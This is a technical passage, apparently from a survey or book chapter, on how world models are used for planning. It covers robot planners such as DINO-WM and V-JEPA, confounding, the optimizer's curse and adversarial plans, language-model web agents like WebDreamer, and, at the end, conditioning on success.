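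The researchers trained the system on demonstrations of two tasks for a two-armed robot, and it succeeded 45 percent of the time on average. When they first trained the predictor on Droid videos with written instructions but no action labels, the average rose to 80 percent. The action network still had to learn from demonstrations that included actions, but most of the improvement came from video without action labels.

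*La-JEPA* (2026) separates prediction from action even further. During training, the system learns to predict the future and generate actions together, which shapes the internal representations that both parts share. The part that generates actions never has access to the predicted future. A safety reviewer looking for a loop that scores predicted outcomes would not find one in either system, although both get some of their skill from prediction.

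### What follows an action and what it causes

A model that takes actions as input may still predict their effects incorrectly. If it is trained on recordings, it learns what usually followed an action when somebody chose it, and that person may have chosen it for a reason the recording leaves out.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a desk through a corridor or through the kitchen. The corridor is crowded on half of all days. Human operators can see whether it is crowded, so they use the corridor when it is clear and the kitchen when it is not. The logs record the route and whether the parcel arrived on time, but not whether the corridor was crowded.

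| Route | On time when the corridor is clear | On time when it is crowded | On time in the logs | On time if the robot always uses this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 96% | 10% | 96% | 53% |
| Kitchen | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model trained on the logs predicts a 96 percent chance of on-time delivery through the corridor, which accurately describes the operators' deliveries. A planner that uses this model will always choose the corridor and will deliver on time in only 53 percent of cases (half of 96 plus half of 10). The crowd is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the choice and the result.

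Statisticians write the observational prediction, 96 percent, as P(on time | corridor). They write the other quantity, 53 percent, as P(on time | do(corridor)), where "do" means that something outside the usual process sets the action. A planner needs the second, but more logs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the first. Recording the crowd, or having the operators choose some routes by tossing a coin, would help estimate the second.

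Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this goes wrong when a model generates the actions itself. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which and always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize:

P(prize | open box 1) = 1

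Now the model has to choose without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, so it becomes certain of winning. The correct calculation averages over the two possible positions of the prize, because a random choice carries no information about them:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. They illustrate it with an imaginary fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. A planning loop around the box model would do no better, because it would rate both boxes as certain wins.

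The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that they can change its beliefs about what comes later but not about what came before. To do this, a programmer has to know which events cause which. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model's first calculation would be right. The programmer could not tell from the records alone whether it did, because they would look the same in both cases. Ortega and colleagues also show that the two calculations agree when the model can see everything the expert's choice depended on.

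This helps explain why V-JEPA 2-AC worked. The camera and the arm's position show most of what an operator responds to, and the arm's movement depends mainly on physics. Confounding is more likely in grasping. An operator can probably judge depth better than a single camera, and closes the gripper when it is in the right place. A model with poor depth information may then learn that closing the gripper usually secures the cup. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that their remaining failures included closing the gripper too soon. Confounding could contribute to this, but so could a shortage of examples of badly timed grasps.

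V-JEPA 2's researchers calculated each action from how far the arm had moved, not from the command it received. If an operator pushed the arm against a table, the data would show a small movement instead of a large one that failed. A planner that commands the large movement could therefore get a wrong prediction. Part of RoboJEPA's training data avoids this problem by using the original commands.

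### Learning about causes from recordings

Recordings can still teach a system about causes if they include experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) studies learners that train only on records of others' actions but can act for themselves when tested. Such a learner can learn to experiment first and then use the results. In the corridor example, it might learn from the logs to drive to the entrance and look before choosing a route, so it would not need to know in advance how often the corridor is crowded.

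The experiments used simplified environments, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work without those simplifications. According to the paper, confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and learning by acting can be much more effective. Explanations in the training data helped, which matters for language models because they train on many written accounts of how people found out what causes what. A developer therefore cannot assume that a language model is useless for planning just because it learned from text without acting.

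## DINO-WM and LeWM: when longer search produces worse plans

The delivery robot's search chose a route through a glass partition because the model's one error made that route look best. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested how often this happens with real planners by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search.

They used other researchers' published world models, which work much like V-JEPA 2-AC. DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder, while LeWM learns its encoder and predictor together. A plan's predicted cost, like the energy in V-JEPA 2, measures how far its predicted result is from the goal image.

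### Success after each round

In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate plans per round. On each of 148 problems, the researchers ran the average of the 30 best candidates in a simulator after every round.

This plan reached the goal in 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. After round 11, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which the researchers calculated from the simulator's image, began to rise. With LeWM, success fell only from 68 to 64 percent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

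On 122 Wall problems, the planner had a working plan after at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, or 52 percent. Tian and colleagues call this percentage the adversarial rate, after adversarial examples, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that someone adjusts until an image classifier labels it a cat.

They repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Some of these failures could be chance, since a plan that barely reaches the goal in one round may barely miss it in the next. But in the other six combinations, the final plan failed on at most 8 percent of such problems, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the failures in the first seven.

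### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A search keeps the plan with the highest estimate, and the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2. So the chosen plan looks, on average, about 3.2 points better than it is, even though the model's estimates are right on average across all the plans.

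Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planners. For L nearly equal candidates with errors of standard deviation σ, the overestimate grows roughly as σ√(2 log L). This formula gives 3.7σ for 1,000 candidates, which is slightly too high. The overestimate grows slowly, averaging about 1.5σ for ten candidates and 4.9σ for a million.

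The model's errors can lead to worse plans when they are larger for bad plans than for good ones, which can happen if the bad plans are unlike anything in its training data. Suppose familiar plans are worth 10 points and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar plans are worth 5 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the average highest estimate for each kind of plan as the search gets larger.

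| Candidates of each kind | Highest estimate, familiar plans | Highest estimate, unfamiliar plans | True value of the plan the search usually picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 or 5 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 5 |

As search continues, the model's estimate of the chosen plan's value rises while the plan's true value falls, as on the Wall task. But when a person asks about one familiar plan, the estimate is usually within a point of the true value. So a model can be accurate on the questions people ask and still be wrong about the plans that search selects.

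In a real search, the candidates are not independent, because each round depends on the last. Tian and colleagues therefore checked how well the model compared candidates within a round. On Wall at round 10, 85 percent of the predicted difference in cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44 percent, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

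In a related result, *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost, over the plans a planner considers, limits the planner's loss. This gap can be large even when the model's average error on recorded data, the usual measure of a world model, is small. *AD-WM* (2026) gives an extreme example, a model that always predicts no change. If a scene changes little from one step to the next, this model has a low error, but it gives every plan the same score.

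Better predictions therefore do not always produce better plans. Lu and colleagues continued training published models in 18 configurations. In their first set of tests, prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only seven. One reason is that removing an error doesn't help the planner if the error raised every candidate plan's score equally, because the ranking stays the same. With RoboJEPA, by contrast, prediction error predicted planning success well. That project compared models trained with widely different amounts of computation, which probably differ more in quality than a model does before and after a little extra training.

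### Checking a plan with the same model

Having the model evaluate the final plan before anyone carries it out is a weak safeguard, because the search has already selected that plan for its good evaluation. Tian and colleagues tested whether the predicted cost could distinguish failing plans from successful ones on problems the planner had solved in at least one round. Using it to pick the failing plan from a pair with one of each would be right 51 percent of the time on Wall and 55 percent on Cube, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

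Other scores based on the prediction reached at most 56 percent on Wall and 63 percent on Cube. These scores measure how unusual a predicted future is, and the futures predicted for failing plans looked normal. On Wall, all but one of those futures ended as close to the training data as a real image does. Scores based on the planned actions reached at most 63 percent.

A planner's measure of distance to the goal can be sound even when longer search produces worse plans. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planners on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner's measure distinguished successes from failures 94 percent of the time when applied to the images that plans really produced, but 54 percent of the time when applied to the model's predictions of those images.

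If a planner searches with the same world model that a reviewer uses to evaluate its plans, the reviewer will tend to approve the planner's mistakes.

### When more search helps

More search often improves plans, at least at first. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a search of 5 rounds of 64 candidates with one of 30 rounds of 300. The larger search made single plans more successful on all three tasks where they tried it. On the Wall task, DINO-WM's success rate rose from 16 to 65 percent.

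That is well above the 39 percent that Tian and colleagues found with the same number of rounds and candidates. Zhang and Li used a different trained copy of DINO-WM, released with a later model called JEPA-WM, so the harm from long searches may vary between copies of the same design.

Jia and colleagues diagnosed individual failures by having the model rate a plan they knew would work. If the model rated this plan above every candidate the planner had tried, the search had failed to find a good plan. Otherwise, the model had rated a bad plan at least as highly as a good one. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures came from the search. On Metaworld, all 67 came from the model's ratings.

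Quadrupling the number of candidates per search round raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The researchers then made the PushT model less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer digits and changed nothing else. On 32 development tasks, the share of failures due to bad ratings rose from 22 percent to 80 percent, and to 100 percent at the lowest precision. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy determines whether more search helps.

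### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' proposed fix is to check each plan against its predicted future. They train a small network on real recordings to infer what the agent did between two successive states. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes any plan whose actions differ from the inferred ones.

Suppose a plan tells a robot to move 10 cm, but the predicted images show it moving 5 cm. The prediction might show the robot at its goal even though the planned actions would not take it there. The planner can detect this mismatch without carrying out the plan.

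DINO-WM and LeWM predict only one state for every five actions, so the network cannot recover each action. Moves of 2, 0, 0, 2 and 1 cm end in the same place as five moves of 1 cm. The network therefore reads back the sum of the five actions, and the planner minimizes

predicted cost + λ × average of ‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²

where zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are successive predicted states, g is the network's reading of the sum, sₜ is the sum in the plan, and λ sets the size of the penalty. On TwoRoom, a network could predict these sums almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average would.

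With the penalty, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 percent. The method leaves the world model unchanged. The small network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it added 0.2 percent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 percent on Cube. The table gives the results for all seven planners with high adversarial rates. MPPI, a related search method, averages the candidates, with more weight on those with a low predicted cost.

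| World model | Task | Search method | Adversarial rate before repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
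| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

Simpler remedies did less for DINO-WM on Wall. Its success rate was 56 percent when the search stopped at its best round, 52 percent when actions were kept within the range of the training data, and 45 percent when the number of candidates was tripled. It was 61 percent when plans were penalized if five versions of the predictor disagreed about them.

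The repair can also make a good planner worse. It brought no significant gain in any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and it lowered success in five of them, in one case from 67 to 52 percent. A developer therefore first has to carry out plans on about 50 problems to find out whether a planner needs the repair.

The method also misses some errors, because it only detects predictions that disagree with the plan's actions. If the delivery robot's model leaves out the glass partition, it predicts that a move north from (2,0) leads to (2,1). A network given those two squares would correctly output a move north, so the plan would get no penalty even though the prediction is wrong about the building.

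*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another possible weakness. With some models, a network easily learned to read actions from predicted states, but what it learned failed on real ones. Tian and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their network on real recordings. But if a model represents actions differently in its predictions, the network may still penalize good plans. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies the same idea to robot models that generate an action and its predicted result together, choosing among candidates by comparing the planned actions with those read back.

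### Training on the planner's own plans

Another approach is to correct the model where the search goes wrong. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran a planner, carried out its plans in a simulator, and trained DINO-WM on what happened. Their planner calculates how a small change to each action would change the plan's predicted score, then adjusts the actions to improve it.

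With replanning, this training raised the planner's success on PointMaze, where a ball moves through a maze, from 68 to 88 percent. Success stayed at 76 percent on PushT and 80 percent on Wall. With the cross-entropy method, success on Wall rose from 82 to 90 percent. Lu and colleagues also compared training with and without the real outcomes of a planner's candidates and found no detectable difference in which plans the model selected.

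Parthasarathy and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no simulator. They slightly altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the correct result. Their planner's success rate rose to 92 percent on PushT and 94 percent on both PointMaze and Wall. These figures come from runs that used replanning and a different search method, so they are not directly comparable with the 76 percent from reading actions back.

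Retraining on the planner's own plans also takes more equipment. It used four B200 graphics cards and a simulator, while the read-back network was trained on one card. A robot developer without a good simulator would have to collect the failures on a real robot.

### Wrong labels and replanning

Much of the result on Wall comes from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on test data looked normal. The search then found plans that used actions that were too large and worked only according to the wrong positions.

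When Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, success rose from 39 to 82 percent and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. Further training on the original labels gave only 42 percent success, on a smaller set of problems. Four of the seven high adversarial rates are from Wall, so they are not independent evidence of a general problem, but Cube and Reacher show that the problem can occur elsewhere. The mistake on Wall is also realistic, because the usual test of prediction error did not reveal it.

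All these experiments took place in simulation, and the main results come from carrying out a single plan without replanning. On Wall, with the published replanning procedure, the unrepaired planner succeeded 88 percent of the time and the repaired one 89 percent. That procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can correct the first. Reading actions back still helped on Cube, where success with replanning rose from 70 to 81 percent.

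Replanning can therefore hide bad plans. Zhang and Li found that when JEPA-WM replanned, it succeeded on PointMaze about 90 percent of the time with either a small or a large search. With a single plan, it succeeded 62 percent of the time with the small search and 77 percent with the large one. After the large search, the top-rated candidate plan was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the final round.

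A planner that replans may also need much less search. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that LeWM succeeded at Cube 74 percent of the time with 13 percent of the usual candidates, and 71 percent of the time with all of them. On Reacher, the smallest search their method allowed still used 80 percent of the candidates.

### Model errors as a safeguard

These results give some support to the claim that a system can be limited to prediction. A company could sell a predictor that answers its customers' questions well but works poorly as a planner.

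But anyone can narrow the gap by shortening the search or replanning after a few steps. On Wall, these two changes more than doubled success without any new training. Inferring actions from a prediction requires the predicted states and some recordings that include actions. A company could withhold the states and sell only a final forecast, but this would not stop a customer from replanning.

A bad planner can also be more dangerous than a system that only predicts. In the Wall environment, the model predicted success for plans that failed, and a robot relying on those predictions would carry out the plans. A high rating is weaker evidence for a plan selected by search than for one a person proposed, so a person reviewing a plan should find out where it came from.

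## WebDreamer and its successors: language models that simulate web actions

A robot planner needs a predictor that takes the robot's movements as input, and Meta had to train one. With a large language model, a programmer can describe an action in words and ask what would happen next. The model's training text includes many accounts of what people clicked, typed and bought, and what happened afterwards. A few prompts may therefore be enough to turn a language model into a planner.

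Much of this research uses websites, where an agent that explores by clicking may submit an order or change a privacy setting, and can't always undo it. If the agent predicts the result of a click first, it can decide against the click without affecting the site.

### One shopping task

Suppose a user wants the cheapest USB cable that is at least two metres long, and the browser shows a shop's search results. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe a program called WebDreamer that would choose the next action as follows:

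1. The language model lists actions that might help and then drops any that look irrelevant. Suppose three remain: sort the results by price, open the "Cables" category, or add the first cable to the basket.
2. For each action, the model describes in words what would change. Sorting would bring the cheapest cables to the top. The category page would show cables of every kind. The basket would contain a cable that may be too short or too expensive.
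3. The model reads each description and rates it as complete (1 point), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program repeats the simulation and the rating several times and takes the average.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows and starts again.

If sorting gets 0.5 three times, the category gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the basket gets 0.5, 0 and 0, the program sorts the results. In code, with shortened prompts:

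```
def choose_action(task, page):
    actions = ask("List useful next actions.", task, page)
    actions = ask("Remove the irrelevant ones.", task, page, actions)
    def rating(action):
        total = 0
        for i in range(SAMPLES):
            change = ask("What would this action change?", page, action)
            total = total + ask("Rate this: 1, 0.5 or 0.", task, change)
        return total / SAMPLES
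    return max(actions, key=rating)
```

Every `ask` can call the same model, and in the main version of WebDreamer they all call GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first two prompts use it to propose and filter candidate actions, the third uses it as a world model, and the fourth uses it to score progress toward the goal. The scaffold adds only the prompts and the selection rule, `max`, but it uses more computation. With three actions and three samples of each, one step takes 20 calls to the model (two to propose and filter, nine to simulate and nine to rate), while an agent that acts directly needs one.

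### From block puzzles to websites

An earlier program, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), gave one language model several of these roles. Hao, Gu and colleagues described it in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). The model was LLaMA-33B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. RAP used it inside Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses.

One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks into a given order. Ordinary code listed the legal moves. The language model estimated how likely each move was and predicted how the blocks would be arranged after it. The code then counted how many of the goal's conditions each predicted arrangement met. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle.

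| Shortest solution | LLaMA-33B writes a plan directly | LLaMA-33B with 20 rounds of search | GPT-4 writes a plan directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 17% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 moves | 2% | 88% | 63% |
| 6 moves | 0% | 42% | 40% |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. When LLaMA-33B wrote ten plans directly and only one had to work, it solved 7 percent of the four-move puzzles and none of the six-move ones. RAP is therefore good evidence against the claim that a system can be kept to prediction, since a loop turned a pure text predictor into a fairly good planner. But the puzzle world was tiny, and the code already contained the rules for legal moves. Success also fell as puzzles got longer, from 74 percent at six moves to 9 percent at twelve, even with a larger model, Llama 2 70B, and ten rounds of search.

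Search mattered less for school mathematics. The model solved 29 percent of problems by reasoning step by step and 47 percent by taking a majority vote over ten such attempts. In RAP, the model proposed sub-questions, answered them and rated its own progress. Ten rounds of this, with the answers combined, solved 52 percent, so most of the improvement was available without planning.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, brought simulation to web agents at about the same time as WebDreamer. They first gave four leading models a web page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models were right 55 percent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. But accurate predictions did help GPT-4o choose actions. When it could see the real result of each of ten possible actions, it chose the correct one 73 percent of the time, up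 from 53 percent.

Chae and colleagues therefore trained a separate world model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 recorded steps. They taught it to describe only what an action changes, because most of a page stays the same after a click. In a sample of 50 of its wrong predictions, 42 percent included things that should not have been on the page, such as products the shop did not sell.

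### Gains, time and horizon

The table compares agents that act directly with the same agents when they simulate actions first. WebArena and VisualWebArena are sets of tasks on copies of websites that researchers host. The other two benchmarks use live websites.

| Study | Tasks | Model that proposes actions | Success acting directly | Success simulating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | WebArena | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 16.6% |
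| Chae and colleagues | WebArena | GPT-4o mini | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | Mind2Web-Live | GPT-4o | 20.2% | 25.0% |

The live tests had only 100 and 104 tasks, so the last gain is just five tasks. The improvement is more convincing because it appears in every row.

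On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took about three or four minutes per task, two to three times as long as acting directly. An agent that searched by actually clicking, and restored the site whenever it backtracked, succeeded slightly more often (26.2 percent) but took 12 to 16 minutes. Searching this way also requires a website that the agent can reset, which real online shops don't allow.

WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. Gu and colleagues also tried two and three steps on Online-Mind2Web, with the model choosing the later actions inside the simulation. The success rate fell but stayed above that of acting directly. The model tended to choose later actions that would help with the task but weren't available on the predicted page. In the cable example, a simulation that starts by opening the wrong category could still continue with a click on the right cable. Every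 first action then seems to lead somewhere useful, so the ratings no longer distinguish good first actions from bad ones. This differs from DINO-WM, where errors made certain bad plans look best.

The format of the predictions may contribute. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that produce text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that short descriptions of changes lose their usefulness fastest as the horizon grows. Such a description leaves out the rest of the page, which the next action may depend on. But on 200 WebArena tasks, the agent built by Chae and colleagues succeeded less often with a world model trained to predict whole pages (14.5 percent) than with one trained to predict changes (22 percent).

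### Rating actions without simulating them

Some of the loop's gain could come from proposing several actions and choosing among them, rather than from the simulation. Researchers can test this by having a model rate each action without simulating its result, as a chess network can rate a move without computing the next position. When Gu and colleagues did this on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, the agent did slightly better than when it acted directly, but much worse than with the full loop. Two other studies give exact figures.

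The second is *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions. They had GPT-4o propose five actions at each step of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

| Study | Acts directly | Rates each action directly | Rates outcomes from an untrained simulator | Rates outcomes from a trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
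| Chae and colleagues, 200 WebArena tasks | not given | 18.0% | 17.5% | 22.0% |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, WebArena-Lite | 13.9% | 21.8% | not tested | 28.5% |

In the second study, the full loop added about 15 percentage points, slightly more than half of which came from comparing actions without any simulation. In the first, using an ordinary language model with two examples in its prompt as the simulator worked no better than using no simulator. A language model can therefore fill all three roles, but the models of 2024 were poor world models.

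The Berkeley team suggests that this is because descriptions of the next page can be accurate but too vague to help anyone choose an action. For example, if the prediction for each of two links is that the user will see more products, a rater can't use the predictions to choose between the links. The team measured this by giving a second model one predicted description and two real pages, one that resulted from the action described and one that resulted from a different action at the same starting point. With GPT-4o's descriptions, the second model picked the right page 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

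They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to pass this test. They merged recorded browsing sessions at pages the sessions shared, which gave them 7,730 pages with several known actions and outcomes. They rewarded the model whenever the second model matched its description to the right page. The trained model reached 81 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for a world model that Gu and colleagues had trained on 3.1 million web interactions. When the team instead trained a model on the same pages to reproduce the next page in full, it scored 48 percent.

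The training rewards only informative prediction and, to a lesser extent, correct formatting. It doesn't label either action as good or bad. Even so, the model's predictions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.8 to 28.5 percent. Even if a developer trained such a model purely as a predictor, it would still be designed for the same comparison a planner makes.

Predictions don't always help a rater. In a separate test, the team gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, predictions from an existing simulator called WebWorld. With the predictions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the better of two actions less often (75.6 percent of the time, down from 77.6) but ranked the best of five actions first more often (51.5 percent, up from 42.8).

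### Correcting an action that fails in simulation

WebDreamer always carries out its highest-rated action, even if all the ratings are low. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, WAC, that handles this case differently. When no action is rated highly enough, WAC gives the model the reasons for the low ratings and prompts it for better proposals. WAC can also consult the world model before proposing anything.

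With Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model from Alibaba, an agent that acted directly and one that used WebDreamer each succeeded on 22.7 percent of the 233 tasks in VisualWebArena. WAC succeeded on 24.5 percent, a difference of about four tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, success was 12.7 percent acting directly, 14.7 percent with WebDreamer and 16.0 percent with WAC. Simulation helped much more with another model, GLM-4.5V. On 56 tasks from a classified-ads site, that model succeeded 21.4 percent of the time acting directly, 33.9 percent with WebDreamer and 37.5 percent with WAC.

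On the same 56 tasks, WAC with Qwen3-VL-Plus did equally well when it began with one proposed action instead of several. This version starts by evaluating that action, but it becomes a search when it requests another after a low rating, even though it never lists several options at once. A service that only criticizes users' plans could likewise become part of a planner if a user's program keeps sending it revised plans.

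### Agents with a perfect simulator

In WebDreamer, code decides when to simulate and what to do with the results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left both decisions to the model. They tested nine models on crossing a grid without falling into a hole, navigating a scene, controlling a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. At each turn, the model could act or try an action in a copy of the environment. The copy was exact, so inaccurate predictions could not have caused any failures.

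| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without a simulator | Success with a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
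| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. GPT-5's average gain was small, but it improved from 77 to 89 percent on the grid and from 6 to 14 percent in Sokoban. When the researchers required models to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task.

A similar test used questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Average accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5 never used the generator.

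Models that called the simulator many times on a task tended to fail it. They got stuck in loops, made new plans without carrying them out, or misread the results. They also often used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. The design of the test may be another cause, because each simulation in the published procedure uses up one of a limited number of turns, so a model that simulates a lot has fewer left for real actions.

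The results are compatible with WebDreamer's gains. Qian and colleagues gave the models an excellent world model but no procedure for generating several actions, simulating each one and keeping the best. They suggest adding such a procedure, which WebDreamer already has. The results may also differ because none of their tasks involved websites. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, discusses their findings alongside those of MCP-Cosmos, a system that improved agents' use of software tools by simulating each step first, and treats the question of when to simulate as unsolved.

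### Simulators for training

A simulator can also be used to train an agent, which can then work without it. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained web agents by reinforcement learning on pages that a language model predicted, mixed with recordings of successful real sessions. The agents could practise without the risk of accidental purchases, and they improved on two standard sets of web tasks.

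In the largest project of this kind, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained two language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how websites, phones, command lines and four other kinds of software respond to an agent. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own prediction test, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. On websites alone it scored 51.0, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.7.

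After practice in this simulator, success on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. It rose to 36.1 percent when the team gave the simulator details of the hidden environment and told it to produce specific difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results. For web search, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds. An agent trained in them scored 50.3 on real searches, compared with 34.0 before training and 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine.

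Another of the team's experiments bears more directly on whether a predictor stays a predictor. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters only to predict the next response from an environment, one response at a time, without using any tools. They then tested it as an agent with no further training:

| Test | Before prediction training | After prediction training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
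| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks, absent from the training) | 53.6% | 64.9% |

In its written reasoning, the model sometimes predicted the result of a command before issuing it. These predictions were right 78.3 percent of the time, up from 69.9 percent before the training. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a message. The model correctly predicted that changing the delivery route would fail because the server checks the recipient first, so it changed the list of recipients instead. Before the training, the model had predicted that the server checks the route first, and it ran out of time.

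The Qwen Team attributes the better results to this kind of prediction before acting. That is plausible, but the training also exercised reasoning and handling long texts, which help with most tasks. The model had already been through general fine-tuning, so it did not start as a pure predictor. Still, training it to predict made it a better agent without an external planning loop.

### How much planning the loop adds

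The loop seems to help most when the model plans badly without it. It raised LLaMA-33B's score on four-move block puzzles from 2 to 88 percent, while GPT-4o gained between about 4 and 15 percentage points on web tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus gained nothing from WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, and GPT-5 gained one point from a perfect simulator. However, the tests used different tasks as well as different models, and GLM-4.5V's gain of 12.5 points doesn't fit the pattern. None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

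The pattern likely arises because newer models already compare options and predict results in their reasoning, as the Qwen model did with the mail server. For these models, the loop repeats that work using many times the compute. Simulating further ahead could add more, but WebDreamer performed worse with longer simulations.

Small gains from the loop therefore don't show that a language model is hard to turn into a planner. A developer who controlled the scaffold around LLaMA-33B would have controlled most of the planning, but a model that looks ahead in its own reasoning would still do much of the planning after someone removed the loop.

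## Decision Transformer and AutoGPT: getting actions by asking for success

WebDreamer chooses an action by using a language model to simulate the outcomes of several candidates and keeping the best. A user can also get an action without comparing candidates, by telling a predictor that someone succeeded and asking which action they probably took. The predicted action tends to be good because good actions are more common among successful attempts than among all attempts.

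### Working backwards from success

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the size of the effect:

P(action | success) ∝ P(success | action) × P(action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot's operators chose between two routes at random, taking A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. Parcels arrived on time on 10 percent of A trips and 60 percent of B trips. Out of 100 deliveries, 9 were on time by route A and 6 by route B, so B accounts for 6 of the 15 successes, or 40 percent. A robot that chooses B 40 percent of the time will be on time in 30 percent of deliveries, twice the operators' 15 percent.

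Engineers can then let the robot make deliveries this way, keep the records of the successful ones and retrain the predictor on them. Out of 100 new deliveries, 24 succeed by B and 6 by A, so B's share of the kept records rises to 80 percent.

| Rounds of conditioning on success | Chance of choosing B | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 58% |
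| 4 | 99% | 60% |

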